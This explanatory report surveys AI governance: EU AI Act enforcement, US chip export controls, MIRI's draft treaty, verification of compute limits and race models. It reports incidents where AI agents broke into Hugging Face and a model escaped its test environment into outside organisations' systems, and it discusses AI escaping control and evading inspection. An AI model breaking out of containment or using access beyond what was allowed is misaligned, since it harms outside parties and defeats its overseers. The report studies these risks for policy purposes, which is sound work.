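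The AI Office is also small. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve in case talks are not enough.

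### Models that stay inside the company

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says the Office reportedly found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use the models.

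In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Legal experts doubt that the EU AI Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for such work. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

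The Commission may have another argument, because the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, but a court might not accept that its developers were testing it there, because they meant to keep it in a closed test.

This gap will matter more if companies use their strongest models to build the next ones. A developer could then run its most dangerous system for months without selling it, and a law based on sales would not apply. The EU could partly close the gap by making safe internal testing a condition for selling the finished model. That would give it some influence, but only over companies that plan to sell in Europe.

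The Act does not apply to military models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exemptions in many of the countries it covers, and notes that governments often regulate military AI through unpublished rules.

### Following the chips

American export controls take effect earlier, when a developer tries to get computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced chips. Its rules can apply long after a chip has left the United States, including when the owner resells it within the same foreign country.

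Chinese companies could legally avoid the controls by renting chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo.

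"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 chips. At 40% of their top speed, 760 chips would need about five months to do the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1. A model that needed ten times as much compute would take them over four years.

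Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An owner that bought chips for other customers must get a licence before using them for Chinese companies above the limit. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there may end up in China.

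A Chinese developer could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. This would be a poor way to train one very large model, but it would work for smaller experiments, which use most of a developer's compute.

American policy has also changed direction several times:

| Date | Change | Effect on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS begins a series of controls on advanced chips | Tighter |
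| November 2023 | Companies with Chinese parents need licences wherever they are | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce a new worldwide licensing system | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS considers sales of chips such as the H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent to Chinese companies | Tighter |

These changes confused people about what was legal. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the 2023 requirement stayed in force after May 2025, but BIS did not publish guidance confirming this until a year later. In the meantime, Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips without licences, according to Quartz (2026).

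Export controls restrict developers by nationality, regardless of their safety record, so they are badly targeted if the aim is to restrain the least careful developers. Z.ai, a Chinese company, scored higher than xAI, an American one, in the AI Safety Index, yet xAI can buy as many American chips as it can afford.

### How much the controls slow Chinese developers

Nobody knows how much of the Chinese developers' three-to-eight-month lag is due to the controls, because a weaker domestic chip industry and less money also hold them back.

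Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast is the best hint of what tighter controls might do, but Moonshot would benefit from persuading Washington to relax the rule.

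More efficient training weakens the controls. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a third of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model after about 7 months, and one with a tenth could do so after about 15. Developers that also learn from published research or distil the leader's models could catch up sooner.

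Chip controls may therefore delay a dangerous ability by only months. They could have a more lasting effect on dangers that depend on scale, because running a million AI agents at once takes a great many chips, even if training the model no longer does.

### Distillation and China's own controls

Chip controls do not stop a company from distilling a rival's model, which means training its own model on the rival's outputs. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The accusation did not make distillation illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, but these terms may be hard to enforce against a developer in China.

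It is also unclear how much a crackdown would achieve. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

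China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. A licensing system could let Beijing stop a company from publishing the parameters of a dangerous model, which would protect other countries too. But simpler licensing for open-source exports suggests that China does not intend to do this often.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to put pressure on governments themselves. States would create an International AI Organization to check whether each country's AI rules meet agreed standards and whether the country enforces them, and to certify the countries that pass. Members would ban imports of goods if the goods or their supply chains used AI from a country that failed. They could also stop exporting chips to that country. Both bans could be conditions of certification, so a member that didn't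 impose them might lose its own certification.

Certifying countries has several advantages over certifying companies. If companies were certified, a careless one could decline to apply and keep working. Under the proposal, a government is responsible for every civilian developer on its territory, including any founded after the inspectors leave. Governments can also search data centres and prosecute offenders, powers that states are unlikely to give an international body. A country would also find it harder to evade a ban, because it cannot easily disguise all its exports, whereas a banned company can sell through another firm.

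The drawback is that a careful company in a country that fails would be punished along with the careless companies there. This might give it a reason to lobby its government for stricter rules.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with a few major countries. Suppose each large member's ban would cost an outsider 1% of its national income, and meeting the standards would cost it 2.5%. The outsider would stay out if there were two large members but join if there were three. Each country that joined would add to the pressure on the rest.

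One model for the proposal is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. FATF's *High-Risk and Other Monitored Jurisdictions* justifies monitoring countries on the grounds that criminals can move money through whichever has the weakest controls. FATF publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, and many of them promise reforms to get off the list. Evidence is mixed on whether a listing drives investors away, so countries may be responding to embarrassment as much as to financial losses.

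An import ban would also be difficult to enforce. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but they cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, perhaps one running on a computer in Germany. A ban on AI services sold from uncertified countries would be much easier to enforce, but it would not cover most of the goods in the original proposal.

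Some founding members might not qualify. If the standards required tests for dangerous abilities before release, the United States would fail today, because federal law does not generally require developers to run them. The proposal also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a certified country could still run a reckless programme of its own.

### Relocation and retaliation

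A developer that dislikes its country's rules may move to a country with laxer ones. Moving does little to avoid the EU's AI Act, since its duties apply to developers that sell in the EU wherever they are based. Under the American chip rules, a subsidiary abroad counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, so a Chinese developer would have to move the parent company to avoid them.

A national limit on training would be easier to escape. A developer could keep its staff at home and rent a data centre in a country without the limit, unless the law covered what domestic companies did abroad. Certification would help, because a country that offered itself as a haven could lose its supply of chips.

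The United States could also restrain foreign developers by making safety testing a condition of its chip export licences. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters seeking a licence to sell to China must already have an outside laboratory test each shipment, and BIS requires a list of remote users in China and several other countries. But American developers do not need an export licence to use chips at home, so other countries would see safety testing as a rule that applies only to foreign developers.

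Governments may also retaliate. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The Commission might face similar threats if it fined OpenAI or Anthropic.

China has already retaliated over chips. In October 2025, soon after the United States extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which many manufacturers depend on. The two governments then reached a truce, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the American rule. Governments could drop safety conditions in the same way if those conditions became part of a trade dispute.

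### Does a longer lead make developers more careful?

Chip controls may also make China less willing to cooperate on safety. In his September essay, Amodei asked companies to slow down, but also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof of a pursuit of "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's eventual cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

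The ministry unfairly treated one executive's essay as American policy. But its objection also applies to the US government's chip rules, because they too aim to keep American technology ahead. A country that expects to stay behind under a safety agreement has little reason to sign one.

Supporters of the controls reply that a longer lead would give American developers more time for safety work before a Chinese model overtook them. But no law or agreement requires these developers to slow down when they are far ahead of China, so they may spend the extra time racing each other. A law requiring them to use part of the lead for safety would make the supporters' argument much stronger and give Chinese officials some evidence that the controls were not only about winning.

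In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by the follower's enmity. Export controls would therefore make the leader safer only if they increased its lead by a larger proportion than they increased the follower's enmity. If they doubled both, the chance of disaster would stay the same.

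## How would an international agreement to limit AI development work?

Under an international agreement, each government would limit the developers on its own territory and let other governments check that it had done so. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles of treaty text, many of them modelled on arms-control treaties.

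The draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

### Who would join, and what they could train

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and the council could act only if both agreed. Each could also veto decisions by a technical body that would coordinate inspections and write the detailed rules. Other countries would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, they might have a couple of years before developers in other countries caught up.

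The draft sets its limits in training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

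The 10²⁴ limit is about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the number low because training methods keep improving, so the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time. Older models have a separate limit because no treaty could recall open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

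### Registering chips and restricting research

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Some owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely.

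Each government would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The council could cap production to stop a country from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner with fewer chips than the registration limit could therefore do the permitted work but would struggle to do the banned work.

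The most controversial part of the draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to train a model across chips in different places, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

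Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on compute would fail unless research were restricted too. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it about sevenfold by itself. If this continued, consumer computers would eventually be enough for dangerous AI. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

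The technical body would have trouble deciding what to restrict, because some research makes models both safer and more powerful. A strict ban could block some of the safety research that the halt is meant to allow time for.

### Inspections, outsiders and the use of force

Inspectors would work continuously at the declared facilities. If a member country suspected another of hiding a facility, it could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

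However, the Executive Council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft partly makes up for the veto by encouraging both powers to use their own intelligence services and giving them everything the technical body learns.

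Countries that stayed out of the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent monitored computing power from members. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. After that, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

The draft treats force as a last resort. A country that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

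Scher and colleagues argue that only a credible threat will deter a government that wrongly expects superintelligence to benefit it. They cite precedents including the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country could start a war as deadly as many of the disasters the agreement is meant to prevent.

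The draft would also let a member attack on evidence it judged credible, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Because the council works by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

### Changing the rules and leaving

The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, while other members could only suggest changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits for 30 days. These powers would help the rules keep up with the technology, but other countries would be signing an agreement that two governments could rewrite without their consent.

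A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still face force afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China would be even harder to compel. The draft leaves out the option of giving each of them a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips.

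Scher and colleagues concede several costs:

- People would lose the benefits of more capable AI.
- The United States would give up its lead.
- Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets.
- The technology industry and financial markets would suffer.
- Governments could misuse the power to track researchers and control chips.

They think the danger of authoritarian rule would be greater without an agreement, because perhaps one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies all these drawbacks. Someone who put the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably prefer an agreement with much smaller drawbacks.

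One of the draft's assumptions is already out of date. The draft lets people keep running existing models because those of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. By November 2026, METR had found that AI help was nearly doubling the pace of improvement at Anthropic. Inspectors would now have to check what existing models are being used for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks would be more invasive and might become impossible.

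### How small could a secret project be?

A compute limit is enforceable only if a banned training run needs more chips than a country can hide. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

Better methods reduce that number every year. The table compares the threefold annual reduction that Scher and colleagues cite with the sixfold reduction that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025.

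| Years from now | Chips needed if compute falls threefold a year | Chips needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. At the sixfold rate, a project that was fairly easy to find might be possible to hide within two years. A violator could also train for a year instead of 100 days, which would cut the initial number of chips needed from 29,000 to 7,900.

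Some frontier models already need less compute than this example assumes. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He attributed most of models' recent improvement to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

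According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some powerful models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. A run of that size would take only 2,900 of the chips in the example.

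backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. It gives the example of Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that only monitored clusters would be large enough to use them. A reply points out that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the very strongest may have used more.

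A secret project may need more chips than the table suggests, partly because many algorithmic improvements work best in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. Epoch AI bases its estimate of these savings on frontier models, so a smaller project might not get all of them.

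The other reason is that the table counts only the final run. A project trying to invent a better model would need many more chips for experiments, most of which it could skip if it copied published methods instead. This gives some support to the draft's ban on publishing such methods.

Even a partly effective research ban would make inspections easier, because a secret project would need more chips. If the ban halved the pace of progress, so that the sixfold saving in chips took two years instead of one, a secret project would need 4,800 chips after two years instead of 800.

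### How inspectors could catch a violation

No single check would find every secret project, so Scher and colleagues combine several.

| Check | What it could reveal | Does it exist for AI today? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Where manufacturers sent new chips | Sales records and export licences do, but not a shared international register |
| Power and satellite data | Large data centres | Yes, but each government collects its own |
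| Inspections | Undeclared chips and banned training | No international inspectorate |
| Monitoring inside data centres | Whether chips are training a model or running one | The methods are at an early stage |
| Devices on chips | A chip's location and use | Not securely enough, as of late 2025 |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret research and hidden sites | Some national legal protection, but no treaty |

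Supply records are promising because few companies make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But records of new sales do not show where older or smuggled chips are now, and China has begun building its own supply chain. If a register of 10 million chips missed 1%, the missing 100,000 could carry out three runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

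Large data centres are visible to satellites, and their electricity use is hard to hide. Several nuclear treaties forbid each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them, and the MIRI draft copies this rule. More efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide, which is one reason the draft restricts research on them.

Inspectors inside a data centre would need to know what its chips were doing. With current methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so limiting the speed of the connections between them could prevent a company from training models while still letting it run them for customers. Inspectors could also have the operator declare every job, then rerun some to check the results. If 1% of the declared jobs concealed banned training, rerunning 300 at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one.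 Inspectors would also have to check that the operator had declared every job, perhaps by comparing the declared jobs with the electricity the chips used.

Devices built into chips could eventually do some of this monitoring remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop devices that could resist covert tampering by a capable state, and they had seen little progress by late 2025. Less secure versions might take only months. Until secure devices exist, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were off.

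People may be the best source of evidence about small projects. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could interview many of them and notice if several disappeared into secret work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The draft agreement would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum. If a country treats such reports as treason, these protections would mainly help whistleblowers who manage to leave.

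Imperfect checks can be powerful in combination. If satellites, inspectors, supply records and insiders each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76%. But a small project can evade several checks for the same reason. A cluster of 800 chips inside a military base might escape both satellites and inspectors, and the chance of exposure from the remaining two checks would be 51%.

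### A treaty without inspectors, and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site.

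The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for most of two decades while other members kept to it. A senior scientist revealed much of the weapons programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

A treaty without inspectors also hurts the countries that comply, because they cannot prove it. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, while Russia accuses the United States.

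The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 did much better. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check that they did. Inspectors could stay outside a former missile factory around the clock, weigh the large vehicles that left and X-ray some of them. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

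The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted 13 years and ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. The treaty worked best while it had inspections, though this does not prove that they would have prevented the breach.

Inspectors could count AI chips much as arms inspectors counted missiles. They would also need to see inside data centres, because a data centre looks much the same from the outside whatever its chips are doing, and a finished model can be sent out over a network. The START treaty of 1991, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, is a closer precedent for this because it required each side to share nearly all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. AI companies would resist sharing comparable data about their training runs, since it could help rivals build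 better models.

### Less restrictive agreements

Governments could let development continue under common safety standards, as in the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed. The scheme's inspectors could learn from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors over 700 nuclear facilities with the help of 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The agency also depends on intelligence from its members, which helped it investigate undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea.

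A system like this would preserve far more of AI's benefits than the MIRI draft. But its inspectors would have to judge whether a new model was safe, which is harder than comparing the uranium in a store with the amount on record, as nuclear inspectors do. METR studied Anthropic's unpublished evidence and still doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Inspectors could more reliably check whether a developer had run the required tests and protected its model from theft.

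An agreement could also limit the work that makes AI more capable, especially when AI does that work. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." Governments would need a way to measure self-improvement. Anthropic has proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a limit based on compute might work. Each company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs into those that could make AI more capable and those that could not. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, research that improves AI's abilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a limit and 20% with one. The company could use much of the rest to serve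 customers, so it would lose less income than if it shut down its chips.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies could cheat by mislabelling research or running it on undeclared chips. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 20% for research could be using 26%. Their plan is for companies, but governments could write the same limit into an agreement and have inspectors audit it. Governments would probably need to cap the total as well as the share, because a limit on the share would weaken as companies grew. A company that more than tripled its compute could do as much research with 20% of it as it had once done with 66%.

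Many governments care more about getting access to AI than about slowing it down. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reflects this view. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led its preparation, and the contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. It proposes a UN-centred system with fair representation and an equal opportunity for every country to develop and use AI. It criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset".

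A framework like this could attract countries that would never accept an American and Chinese council with the power to amend their obligations. But an equal right to develop AI conflicts with a limit on the most dangerous models, because if every country is allowed to catch up with the leaders, a disaster could start in more places. Governments could reduce the conflict by guaranteeing poorer countries the use of existing models in return for giving up dangerous training. The MIRI draft suggests something similar, that members could get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

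Countries could also begin with small steps and add limits later. Scher and colleagues outline a path that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to launch the first AI-driven cyberattack on power grids, hospitals or other essential services. The two governments would then set up secure communication lines and warn each other before major training runs. Each step would give them practice at checking each other's statements while being deceived would still do fairly little harm.

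### When should the limits end?

A government may refuse to sign if it cannot see how the limits would end. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none sets specific criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Most explain only how an unhappy member can leave.

Finke judges possible conditions for raising a compute limit by how accurately they would track the danger, how easily members could verify them, and how much control they would leave to each country:

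| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | National control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Countries have created a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium |

The most accurate condition is hard to define. Members could ask a panel of experts, but the panel might weigh the dangers differently from the governments. They could instead require a model to pass a safety test, although passing may prove little. Finke describes a company that had people spend a total of 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards. None found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

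Companies would also have a strong financial reason to satisfy the condition without making AI any safer. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cheat too, for example by causing an AI incident.

Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax them. If the members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until the danger had passed. They suggest waiting for a strong record of solving alignment problems over many years, a consensus among experts, and good controls on misuse.

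An expiration date would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would favor any country that wanted to start racing again, because that country could reject every proposal and refuse an extension. If the limits instead lasted until the members agreed to lift them, cautious countries would have the advantage, and others would be more reluctant to join.

Finke would let a member leave with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the MIRI draft. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, and Finke wants members to be able to respond if an outsider starts building one. But a member planning to race could prepare its own data centres before giving notice, so the others might have very little time to react.

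Finke's plan assumes a limit on compute but no ban on research, so models would keep improving under it. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling sixfold a year, then after five years a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes nearly 7,800 times as much compute today. Progress would probably slow without large experiments to guide it, but members might still have to lower the limit several times before they could safely raise it.

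## Would the United States and China agree to limits and keep them?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has agreed to limit what its developers may build. To accept a limit, each would have to believe that it served its interests and that the other would keep to it. Both judgements depend on how much worse each country's leaders think it would be to lose control of AI than to lose the race.

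### When restraint serves a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium often say that no state would choose to stop work on superintelligence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this claim with a model of two states competing to build superintelligence. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so it causes no disaster if it wins. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, its AI has a 15% chance of escaping control and ruining both countries. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers.

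The outcomes have these values:

- Winning safely is worth 1.
- Losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- A disaster is worth −C to both states.

A state that races while its rival pauses also improves its chance of winning, from 50% to 82% if the two are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about the technology.

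Suppose W is 1. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C, so pausing is better once C exceeds about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.182 − 0.123C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so pausing is better only once C exceeds about 8.9.

The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 1.6 and a stag hunt between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. The paper's formulas give different thresholds when the states or the prize change:

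| Situation | Both can settle on pausing if C is at least | Both will pause if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, and the loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, and losing is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, the loser gets nothing, and uncertainty is twice as high | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One state has a 73% chance of winning if both make the same choice, and the loser gets nothing | 2.8 | 4.3 |

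When the loser gets nothing, a C of 1 means that the difference in value between losing and a disaster equals the difference between winning and losing. A government that considers defeat as bad as a disaster has a C of 0 and will race. Making defeat less frightening lowers both thresholds, so a credible promise to share the benefits of AI could help secure an agreement as much as another warning about the dangers.

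Whether a state pauses also depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same risk, but if one of two equal states thought racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, with the same gain in speed, it would match its rival's pause only if C were at least 6.8. A government can therefore accept that losing control would be terrible and still race because it thinks the chance is small.

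The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. In the last row of the table, the leader would match a pause once C reached 0.4, but the follower would do so only once C reached 2.8. If the lead were much larger, so that the leader had a 95% chance of winning, the leader would pause whatever the follower did, but the follower would race unless C was at least 3.9.

American companies are ahead, so on this model the beliefs of Chinese leaders matter most. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but their evidence gives little indication of what Chinese leaders believe. It comes mainly from American polls, international open letters, British and American policy, and AI summits. The policies they cite include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

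The model's pause is also milder than a real moratorium, because one state still wins safely when both pause. A halt lasting decades, like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, would leave both without a superintelligence. A government that liked the present balance of power might prefer the longer halt, while one counting on AI for economic growth might reject it.

### Could racing defeat its own purpose?

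*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the more power superintelligence would give its owner, the more dangerous it would be for the United States to race to build it. If superintelligence would bring overwhelming military power, as supporters of a race believe, a rival that understood this would have a reason to attack before the project succeeded. A hurried project would also be more likely to lose control of its AI. If the project did succeed, the few people in charge might escape democratic limits on their power.

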